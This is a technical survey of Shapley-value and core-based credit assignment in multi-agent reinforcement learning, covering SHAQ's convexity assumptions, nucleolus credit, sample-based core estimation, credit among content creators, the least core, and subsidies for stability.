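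SHAQ resembles VDN. In each step the agents' Q-values must add up to the team's reward plus γ times the sum of their best Q-values in the next state. Unlike VDN, SHAQ multiplies an agent's Q-value by a learned factor when the agent takes an action other than the one with its highest Q-value. On one StarCraft map the factor settled at about 1.10, and fixed factors near that value worked less well.

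The experiments used two standard benchmarks of the time, with five training runs for each setting. In Predator-Prey, eight predators on a 10 by 10 grid hunted eight prey that moved at random. Two predators earned a reward of 10 for capturing prey together, and a predator that tried alone received a penalty. SHAQ solved the task at every penalty level. VDN also did well, but QMIX became clearly worse at a penalty of 2.

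In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a battle against the game's built-in opponent and sees only its surroundings. SHAQ had the best median win rate on five of six hard maps, and a weighted version of QMIX beat it on the other. Wang and colleagues compared SHAQ with the older SQDDPG on three maps, and SQDDPG learned only the simplest.

The credits looked sensible. In Predator-Prey, two predators making a capture received 4.29 and 4.06. Two that stood next to a prey without trying to capture it received 3.29 and 3.12, and two far from any prey received 2.47 and 2.84. In a StarCraft battle with three soldiers a side, a soldier that faced away from the enemy and was out of range received 0.84, less than either of the two that were fighting.

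### Disjoint and overlapping coalitions

The stability theorem needs a condition on the coalitions' worths. The printed condition, for a state s, is

v(S∪T, s) ≥ v(S, s) + v(T, s),

and the paper assumes that S and T have no member in common. This is superadditivity. Without that assumption the condition would be absurdly strong. Taking T = S would give v(S, s) ≥ 2v(S, s), and since rewards in this model are never negative, every coalition would be worth 0.

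The proof in the appendix follows Shapley's 1971 argument. For example, when the third member of a coalition C arrives, the proof applies the condition to the first three members of C to arrive and to the group of everyone who arrived before the third. These two groups share the first two members of C to arrive. The proof's inequality includes the worth of this shared part, so it is the full convexity inequality, which the printed condition does not imply.

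The glove market shows that this gap matters. The market can be modelled as a single state that repeats forever, in which each agent's only action is to offer its glove. This game is superadditive, so it meets the printed condition, but its Markov Shapley value, (1⅔, 1⅔, 6⅔) when γ = 0.9, is outside the Markov core. The Shapley value of the one-shot market is also outside its core. The majority game meets the printed condition too, but its Markov core is empty.

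The 2019 paper makes the same mistake. It defines a convex game by the inequality for disjoint coalitions, then cites Shapley for the claims that the core is nonempty and contains the Shapley value. The SHAQ appendix also wrongly claims that this inequality holds exactly when no agent ever lowers a coalition's value by joining. The three firms from the last section, without outsiders, are a counterexample. Any group of them earns 144 per step, so no firm ever lowers a group's value by joining, but two firms earn a total of 288 separately and only 144 together.

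The condition in the SHAQ paper is almost certainly meant to be ordinary convexity. The paper calls it supermodularity in the conclusion, and a remark in the appendix uses it to show that agents add more to larger coalitions. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024), does not correct the definition. It first states the full inequality and notes that a superadditive game need not be convex, but then adopts the version for disjoint coalitions "for conciseness", uses that version to define the Markov convex game, and applies it to overlapping coalitions when it repeats the appendix remark.

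The repair is to require the full inequality in every state. Shapley's theorem then applies to each state's game separately, so the Markov Shapley value is in the Markov core. However, the repaired theorem covers far fewer environments.

### Convexity in the benchmark tasks

SHAQ and the Shapley Q-value work both assume convexity rather than deriving it from an environment's rewards and transitions, although the retried project in the last section showed how transitions alone can destroy it. The assumption seems to fail often in the benchmark tasks, judging by small versions of them.

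In a version of SHAQ's Predator-Prey with three predators and one prey, a predator alone earns nothing, and any two can make the capture. If a pair needs t more steps than all three do, its worth is the whole team's worth times γᵗ. The core is nonempty only if three times a pair's worth is at most twice the team's, so γᵗ must be at most 2/3. SHAQ's experiments used γ = 0.99, so t would have to be more than 40. On a 10 by 10 grid, a third predator is unlikely to save that many steps, so the core is probably empty.

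The reward in the older Prey-and-Predator task is minus the distance between the prey and the nearest predator, with a bonus of 10 for a capture. On a step without a capture, a coalition's worth can be defined as the reward computed from its members alone. If predators 1, 2 and 3 are at distances 1, 2 and 10, they are worth −1, −2 and −10 alone. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} are worth −1, {2, 3} is worth −2, and all three together are worth −1.

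This game meets the condition for disjoint coalitions, since a merged coalition keeps only the shorter of the two distances. It is not convex, because for the overlapping pairs {1, 3} and {2, 3} convexity would require −1 − 10 ≥ −1 − 2, which is false. The Shapley value is (1⅔, ⅔, −3⅓). Predators 1 and 3 together receive −1⅔, although they are worth −1 without predator 2, so the Shapley value is outside the core.

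In the three-player notation of the earlier sections, with distances d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ d₃, the game is convex only if d₂ = d₃. The Shapley value is in the core as long as d₃ is at most 3d₂. So convexity almost never holds, but the Shapley value is in the core in many positions. For a team with a discount factor near 0, the induced game in each state is close to this one-step game. Over longer horizons the predators can move, and the worths depend on how quickly each group can close in.

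### Policies that ignore the coalition

The theory also assumes that an agent's policy does not change when a coalition forms. A related assumption is that the policy that maximises an agent's contribution to one coalition also maximises its contribution to every other. Wang and colleagues defend this with an example in which an agent twice chooses 0, 0.15 or 0.25. Its contribution to one coalition is greatest when the two choices add up to 0.5, and its contribution to the other grows with their sum, at least over this range. Choosing 0.25 twice is therefore best for both. The example proves that such games exist, but many ordinary tasks do not satisfy the assumption.

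The game with three guards and two doors is one of them. At even odds, two guards should cover different doors of one site, so at least one of them has to choose its door depending on the other. Suppose instead that guards 1 and 2 always stand at the left door and guard 3 always stands at the right one. Guard 3 and either of the others then together earn 1, while guards 1 and 2 together earn nothing. Fixing the policies has turned the majority game into the glove market. The core is no longer empty, but its only division gives everything to guard 3. Guards 1 and 2 would reject that division in practice, because one of them could walk to the other door.

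The assumption also helps to show that the credits add up. Suppose agent 1 can work alone or prepare a joint job. Working alone earns 6 whether or not agent 2 is present. The joint job earns 10 if agent 2 is present and nothing otherwise, and agent 2 earns nothing by itself. The joint job is better for the team, but agent 1's Shapley credit is 6 for working alone and 5 for the joint job, the average of 0 and 10. If agent 1 maximises its own credit, it works alone and the team earns 6 instead of 10.

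The agents are worth 6 and 0 separately and 10 together, so this game is convex and its Shapley value, (8, 2), is in the core. A credit rule can therefore give a stable division and still lead an agent to learn the wrong action. With equal shares, agent 1 would learn the right action here, since it would get 5 from the joint job and 3 from working alone.

### Equal credit at the best actions

In the equations behind SHAQ, an agent's credit is a weight times the team's Q-value, minus an offset. At the agents' best actions, Wang and colleagues set every weight to 1/n, so all agents receive the same credit. They call this extremely fair because it treats agents that all perform optimally alike, whatever their roles.

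An equal split of credit is usually neither the Shapley value nor in the core, even in a convex game such as the warehouse game. For a squad of identical soldiers in similar positions, the equal split is close to the Shapley value, which may be why the difference did not show in the simpler battles.

The equations do not require equal weights. At the best actions, any positive weights that add up to 1 satisfy them, including each player's Shapley share of the total. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that other solutions exist and leave open why training tends towards the equal one.

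The offsets were meant to cover agents that contribute nothing. But the conditions require every weight to be positive, every offset to be at least 0, and the offsets, each divided by its agent's weight, to add up to 0, so every offset must be 0. Each agent's credit is then a positive fraction of the team's value and can be 0 only if the team's value is 0. As printed, the equations therefore exclude agents that contribute nothing, though the Shapley value is supposed to identify such agents.

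### Credit for agents that cannot leave

For most of these applications, a good reply to the objections about stability follows from Garrido-Merchán's point about ownership. If one company owns all the robots, none of them can leave, so a division outside the core may still be a good training signal.

Wang argues similarly in the thesis that if an agent's best policy is the same in every coalition, learning from Shapley credits changes how the team divides its reward but not which policies are optimal. On this view, the purpose of the Shapley value is fairness and interpretability. The theorem about the Markov core helps interpret the credits, but the algorithm can run without the theorem.

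The experiments measure learning speed, win rates and whether the credits look reasonable. They do not test whether the credits are in the core, because they do not train smaller coalitions separately to find out what those coalitions could earn. SHAQ's results are evidence that its update rule worked well on those benchmarks, and that would still be true if every state's game had an empty core.

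The reply does not cover agents with different owners, such as vehicles from rival firms or generators in a power network. Claiming that none of them gains by leaving requires first checking the coalitions' actual worths.

### Nucleolus credit

The nucleolus lies in the core whenever the core is nonempty, even if the game is not convex. In the glove market it gives everything to the owner of the scarce glove. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses it to divide credit in tasks that consist of several subtasks, such as attacking different enemy units. The team can split into small coalitions, one for each subtask, and later join up again.

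They define a Markov nucleolus for each state and joint action, and assume that, like the ordinary nucleolus, it is unique and lies in the Markov core if that core is nonempty. The algorithm approximates it. One network estimates what each coalition could earn, and the training target includes the largest complaint of any coalition, multiplied by a weight that the algorithm adjusts as it learns. The credits therefore rise while some coalition has a complaint, so they no longer add up to the team's expected reward. If the core is empty, some coalition has a complaint under every division of that reward, so the algorithm can satisfy all coalitions only by giving out more credit than the team has earned.

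In a superadditive game, splitting up cannot increase a team's total payoff, so the argument for small coalitions here is that they make learning easier by reducing the combinations of actions to search. Li and colleagues illustrate this with three StarCraft battles where some units draw enemy fire while others attack.

They compared the method with VDN, QMIX, weighted QMIX and SHAQ on six StarCraft maps and on a Predator-Prey task with eight predators and four prey. In Predator-Prey it learned quickly, but QMIX reached the best final result. The approximate final win rates on three of the harder StarCraft maps were:

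| Map | Nucleolus | VDN | QMIX | SHAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five marines against six | Near 100% | Never above 40% | Near 100%, but slowly | 70% |
| Eight marines against nine | 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Corridor (6 units against 24) | Above 90% | 80% | Never above 20% | Never above 20% |

Li and colleagues found SHAQ well behind VDN on the Corridor map, where the SHAQ team had found it ahead. The SHAQ team trained for five million steps on that map. Li and colleagues trained for at most two and a half million and used a different code base for the baselines. Rankings on these maps evidently depend on such choices, so it is hard to attribute an algorithm's lead to the game theory behind it.

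### Equal pay plus a bonus

*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides half of the team's value equally among the agents, like a base salary, and the other half in proportion to their Shapley values, like a bonus. The equal shares are meant to keep training stable when estimates of individual contributions are poor. The paper's definition of a convex game includes the full inequality for overlapping coalitions, and it states a theorem that this mixed division is in the core of any convex game.

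The theorem is false. Suppose player 1 earns 4 alone, player 2 earns nothing alone, and the two earn 5 together. The game is convex, and its Shapley value is (4½, ½). An equal split is (2½, 2½), so the mixed division is (3½, 1½), and player 1 would rather work alone for 4. Player 1 has a reason to leave whenever the equal part makes up more than a quarter of the total. In the warehouse game, by contrast, the mixed division is (13⅓, 13⅓, 9⅓), which is in the core.

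Ding and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three sets of simulated control tasks, especially on those that require close coordination. One set is Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent controls some of the joints of a single robot and no group of agents could leave.

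## Finding a stable division from samples

Often the only way to find out what a smaller team could earn is to let it try. Each trial gives one noisy result, so we have to estimate each team's worth by averaging a limited number of trials.

### Noise and the convexity test

In the earlier task, worth 1, all three agents together always succeed and any two succeed with probability p. If p is 0.45, the game is convex, because the worths of any two pairs add up to 0.9 and convexity requires a total of at most 1. But if each pair's worth is estimated from 100 trials, one pair may succeed 52 times and another 49 times, giving estimates that total 1.01. In about 15 percent of such experiments, the estimates for some two pairs total more than 1, and the game looks nonconvex. With 1,000 trials per pair, this happens in about one in 100,000 experiments.

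More trials help here because the inequality holds by a margin. At p = 1/2 the game is still convex, but the worths of two pairs add up to exactly 1, so any overestimate of that total breaks the inequality. The test then wrongly reports that the game is not convex nearly three times in four. Extra trials make the violations smaller but not less frequent.

A game is strictly convex with margin ς if a player's contribution rises by at least ς for every additional player already in the coalition. The margin is 0.1 when p is 0.45 and 0 when p is 1/2. Each test inequality contains four worths, so a game with margin ς still passes every test if no estimate is off by more than ς/4. The number of trials needed for that accuracy is proportional to 1/ς², so halving the margin quadruples it.

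A false alarm about convexity does not mean that the Shapley value is unstable. At p = 1/2 the equal split gives each pair 2/3, well above its worth of 1/2. A strict margin, however, guarantees such a cushion in every game. In the proof of Shapley's theorem, a member of S who arrives after k outsiders now adds at least kς more than it would add to the earlier members of S alone. In a random order, each outsider arrives before each member half of the time. The Shapley value therefore gives S at least

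v(S) + ς·|S|·(n − |S|)/2.

The warehouse game has a margin of 2, so by this formula every coalition smaller than N receives at least 2 more than its worth. The smallest actual surplus is 2⅔.

### Learning a point in the core

Testing whether a ten-player game is convex requires trials with all 1,022 smaller coalitions. *Learning the Expected Core of Strictly Convex Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Tran, Ta and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of that work by assuming strict convexity. Its algorithm searches for a point in the core of the expected game, given the grand coalition's expected reward. In each round it chooses one coalition and observes one random reward between 0 and 1.

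The marginal vectors of a convex game are the corners of its core, so if the worths were known exactly, one marginal vector would be enough to give a stable division. But an estimate of a corner can easily fall just outside the core, so the algorithm estimates n corners, one for each of n joining orders, and returns their average. For the order 2, 3, 1, it runs trials with the coalitions {2}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, averages the results for each coalition, and uses the differences between successive averages to estimate the marginal vector.

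The algorithm needs at least n corners, where n is the number of players. With three players, the core lies in a plane. Two corners give only a line segment, and small errors at both ends can shift it off any given point. A triangle has interior points that stay inside it despite small errors in its corners. The algorithm stops when each estimated corner is far from the line through the other two, relative to the remaining uncertainty. With more players, it uses the plane through all the other corners instead of a line.

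Finding a core division from samples requires a core with an interior, which convexity guarantees only when it holds with a strict margin. Suppose two players earn 1 together and 0.5 each alone, on average. The only core division is (0.5, 0.5). If they instead averaged 0.501 and 0.499 alone, the only core division would be (0.501, 0.499). Both games are convex, and telling them apart takes more trials as the gap between their averages shrinks. Tran and colleagues proved that when the core has no interior, no algorithm can guarantee a core point from finitely many samples with more than 80 percent confidence. The theorem concerns exact membership in the core, so players who would overlook a loss of 0.001 could still settle on either division.

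For strictly convex games, the algorithm succeeds with probability 1 − δ after a number of trials of order

n¹⁵ · log(n/(δς)) / ς⁴.

That bound is for one joining order and the n − 1 orders made by swapping two adjacent players in it. Using the n cyclic orders instead (1, 2, 3, then 2, 3, 1, and so on) reduces the n¹⁵ in the bound to n⁵, provided the corners are far enough apart. They usually were in simulations with up to 1,000 players, but nobody has proved that they are for all strictly convex games.

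Even the better bound, n⁵/ς⁴, grows faster with n than the factor n⁵ suggests. The k-th player to join adds at least (k − 1)ς, and the contributions add up to at most 1, so ς cannot exceed 2/(n(n − 1)). The ratio therefore grows at least as fast as n¹³. For ten players with a margin of ς = 0.01, it is 10¹³ before any constants.

A team that knows its margin can use far fewer trials by estimating the Shapley value. It draws a random joining order, runs one trial with each coalition that forms along the way, credits each player with the difference between successive results, and averages these credits over many orders. The payments always add up to the known total, so a coalition's error is at most the largest individual error times the number of its members or of its outsiders, whichever is smaller. If no player's estimate is off by more than nς/4, the cushion derived above covers that error,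 and the division is in the core. For ten players, a margin of 0.01 and 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, shows that about 19,000 orders, or 170,000 trials, are enough. The corner method has the advantage that it works without knowing the margin and stops once the data are sufficient.

Tran and colleagues tested the algorithm on random games with two to ten players. With a margin of about 0.1/n, the number of trials grew in line with the n⁵ bound. In a second set of games the guaranteed margin was 0, and the number of trials still grew more slowly than exponentially, which they take as a sign of robustness. But those games were convex, and a player's contribution typically rose with each additional coalition member, so the margin was 0 only in the worst case.

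The algorithm does not check that the game is convex, so it can return a wrong answer when the game is not. In the majority game, for example, the cyclic orders give the marginal vectors (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). These form a large triangle, so the algorithm would soon stop and return the equal split as a core division, although the core is empty.

### Estimates that do not assume convexity

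*Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games* (Pantazis, Franci and colleagues, 2023) describes a more cautious approach. Each coalition collects its own samples and considers every probability distribution within a chosen distance of the one observed in them. Its worth is the highest expected payoff under any of these distributions. The distributionally robust core is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least this worth.

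If the true distribution is among those that each coalition considers, then each coalition's raised worth is at least its true worth, so every division in the robust core is also in the true expected core. This holds whether or not the game is convex. As the number of samples grows and the distance shrinks at a suitable rate, the robust core converges to the true expected core.

The method has to be right about every coalition at once. The overall confidence is the product of the coalitions' separate confidences, so 95 percent overall confidence with ten players allows an error probability of only about 1 in 20,000 for each coalition. Tran and colleagues point out that the method needs at least one sample from every coalition, or about a thousand samples for ten players and a billion for thirty.

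The robust core can also be empty when the true core is not, a case that Pantazis and colleagues exclude by assumption. In the task for two or three agents, the true core is nonempty when p is 0.6, since that is below 2/3. But if the trials give 0.6 for each pair and the allowance for error is 0.1, each pair counts as worth 0.7. The three pairs then total 2.1, more than twice the 1 that the whole team earns, so no division can give every pair at least 0.7.

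Even with a table of worths, the core can be hard to describe because it can have thousands of corners. In *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games*, Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano (2025) draw random directions and find the core division that lies farthest in each. Every such division is a corner, and the estimate consists of all weighted averages of the corners found. It never contains a point outside the core, and it approaches the whole core as the number of directions grows. Only the directions are random, and the method treats the worths as exact.

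In a game about reordering a queue of eight customers, the core had 1,405 corners. A thousand random directions found about 543 of them and covered 97 percent of the core's volume in two seconds. A nonconvex game with ten players had only 20 corners, but a thousand directions covered 62 percent of the volume, and it took ten thousand to reach 97 percent. To check a single division, such as the Shapley value, it is simpler to compare it with every coalition's worth, which also gives a certain answer. The estimate is more useful for seeing how much room the players have to bargain. If it is computed from the raised worths of the robust method, it lies in the true core with the same confidence as that method provides.

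### Credit among content creators

When a language model answers a question from several web pages, a platform may want to share the revenue among the pages' creators. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) treats the creators as players. The worth of a group is the value of the answer the model would have given from that group's pages alone. The platform never observes this value for most groups, so it relies on estimates, for example from another model that grades the answers.

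Suppose the platform pays a marginal vector computed from its estimates. Harris and colleagues give two guarantees, depending on which game is convex. Under either one, the division is in an approximate core, or ε-core, in which no coalition falls short of its worth by more than ε.

If the true game is convex, ε is at most twice the sum of the estimation errors for the coalitions that form along the chosen joining order. In the warehouse example, suppose the estimates are 11 instead of 10 for player 1 and 25 instead of 26 for players 1 and 2 together. The order 1, 2, 3 then gives the division (11, 14, 11). The errors sum to 2, so no coalition can be short by more than 4. The only coalition that is short is players 1 and 2, by 1. Errors for other coalitions don't matter, because the method never uses their worths. The same bound, averaged over all orders, applies to the Shapley value of the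 estimated game.

If the estimated game is convex, its Shapley payments are in its core, so no coalition can fall short of its true worth by more than the largest estimation error for any coalition. With ten players and an error of 0.01 for every coalition, this bound is 0.01, while the other bound is 0.18. But the smaller bound requires accurate estimates for all coalitions.

Neither guarantee fits their own experiments well. In those experiments, a group of documents is worth 1 if the model can answer the question from them and 0 otherwise. Such a game is convex only if, whenever two groups are each enough to answer the question, the documents they share are also enough. This condition fails when two pages each contain the answer.

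For games that are not convex, Harris and colleagues choose the division that makes the largest shortfall of any coalition as small as possible. With 32 documents, computing it exactly would take about four billion constraints, one for each coalition. Their method starts with a few coalitions, finds the best division for those, looks for a coalition that this division underpays, adds it and repeats. On one set of questions, using random search to find underpaid coalitions, the method took a median of about 2,200 calls to the language model, against 8,192 for a fixed random sample, and the results were equally stable. Stability was still poor, as one held-out coalition in a hundred was short by about 0.64 or more, out of a total of 1.

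Theorems about fixed random samples, such as the one in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* (2025), promise only that few coalitions are underpaid, and a few can matter a great deal. Suppose that the first 16 of 32 documents are all needed and together suffice, but the estimate wrongly counts the other 16 as sufficient too. The estimate is wrong for about one coalition in 65,000. Yet it makes the best division look like half for each group of 16, which leaves the first group short by 1/2. (Harris and colleagues' printed formula for this example has "and" where the argument needs "or".)

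### The least core and the nucleolus

If the core is empty, some coalition is short under every division. The least core consists of the divisions that make the largest shortfall as small as possible. It is the ε-core for the smallest ε that leaves any division at all, and a linear program finds it:

minimise ε, subject to x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every nonempty coalition S smaller than N.

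In the majority game, each pair must receive at least 1 − ε. Adding the three conditions gives 2 ≥ 3(1 − ε), so ε is at least 1/3, and only the equal split achieves ε = 1/3. A pair can still gain 1/3 by leaving, so the equal split is stable only if a pair loses at least that much when it leaves, for example by forfeiting a deposit.

Harris and colleagues show that if every estimated worth is within δ of its true value, then the estimate of ε, the smallest possible shortfall, is also within δ of its true value. An estimated ε larger than δ therefore means that the true core is empty. If the estimate is smaller, the true core may or may not be empty.

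If ε may be negative, the same program applies to games with a nonempty core, where it maximizes the smallest surplus. In the warehouse example, the best ε is −3. Player 3 must then get 7, and players 1 and 2 can share 29 in any way that gives each at least 13. As *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) points out, applications need a rule for choosing one division from such a set.

The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is a single division defined by coalitions' complaints, where the complaint of a coalition S about a division x is v(S) − x(S). To find it, take the divisions whose largest complaint is as small as possible, then keep those whose second-largest complaint is as small as possible, and so on until one remains. In the majority game it is the equal split, because that is the only division in the least core. In the warehouse example it is (14½, 14½, 7), close to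 the Shapley value of (14⅔, 14⅔, 6⅔).

The nucleolus, which Li and colleagues adapted for credit in reinforcement learning, is not additive. The warehouse game, for example, is a sum of unanimity games, and in each of these the nucleolus splits the prize equally among the players needed to win it. Those equal shares add up to the Shapley value, which differs from the nucleolus of the whole game. So if a team pays the nucleolus of whichever game occurs, its average payments may differ from the nucleolus of the expected game.

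The least-core value can also be hard to compute, because its linear program has a constraint for every coalition. It is easier to compute for convex games, where the algorithm in *Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) takes at most 2n − 2 rounds for n players, if it can look up the worth of any coalition.

### Subsidies from outside

Somebody who wants the team to stay together can offer a subsidy that the players receive only if nobody leaves the grand coalition. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest such subsidy that makes the core nonempty. In the majority game the payments must total 3/2, so the subsidy is 1/2 and each player gets 1/2. The odd teams of guards, who needed 3/2 − 2q to stay together, are another example.

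Raising every player's payment by the least-core ε removes all complaints, so the cost is at most nε. The cost is often lower, because paying one player more raises the total payment of every coalition that contains that player. In the majority game nε is 1, twice the actual cost.

Bachrach and colleagues proved that in superadditive games the subsidy never exceeds (√n − 1)·v(N). The subsidy can come close to this bound. Suppose there are seven players, and a coalition earns 1 if it contains one of the trios {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7} and {3,5,6}, and 0 otherwise. Any two trios share a player, so two disjoint coalitions can't both win, and the game is superadditive. A stable division must pay each trio at least 1. Each player belongs to three trios, so adding the seven conditions counts every payment three times. The payments must therefore total at least 7/3, and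 the sponsor has to add 4/3 to the prize of 1.

If a coalition's worth depends only on its size, their proof gives a better limit on the subsidy, v(N). For voting games in which players have different weights, they showed that finding the exact subsidy is computationally intractable in general, although an efficient algorithm can approximate it as closely as one likes.

Of these remedies, only a subsidy removes every coalition's reason to leave, and it does so by paying the members more in total than the team earns. The sponsor must be able to tell when a group has left and withhold the money, and must value the whole team's cooperation at more than the subsidy costs.
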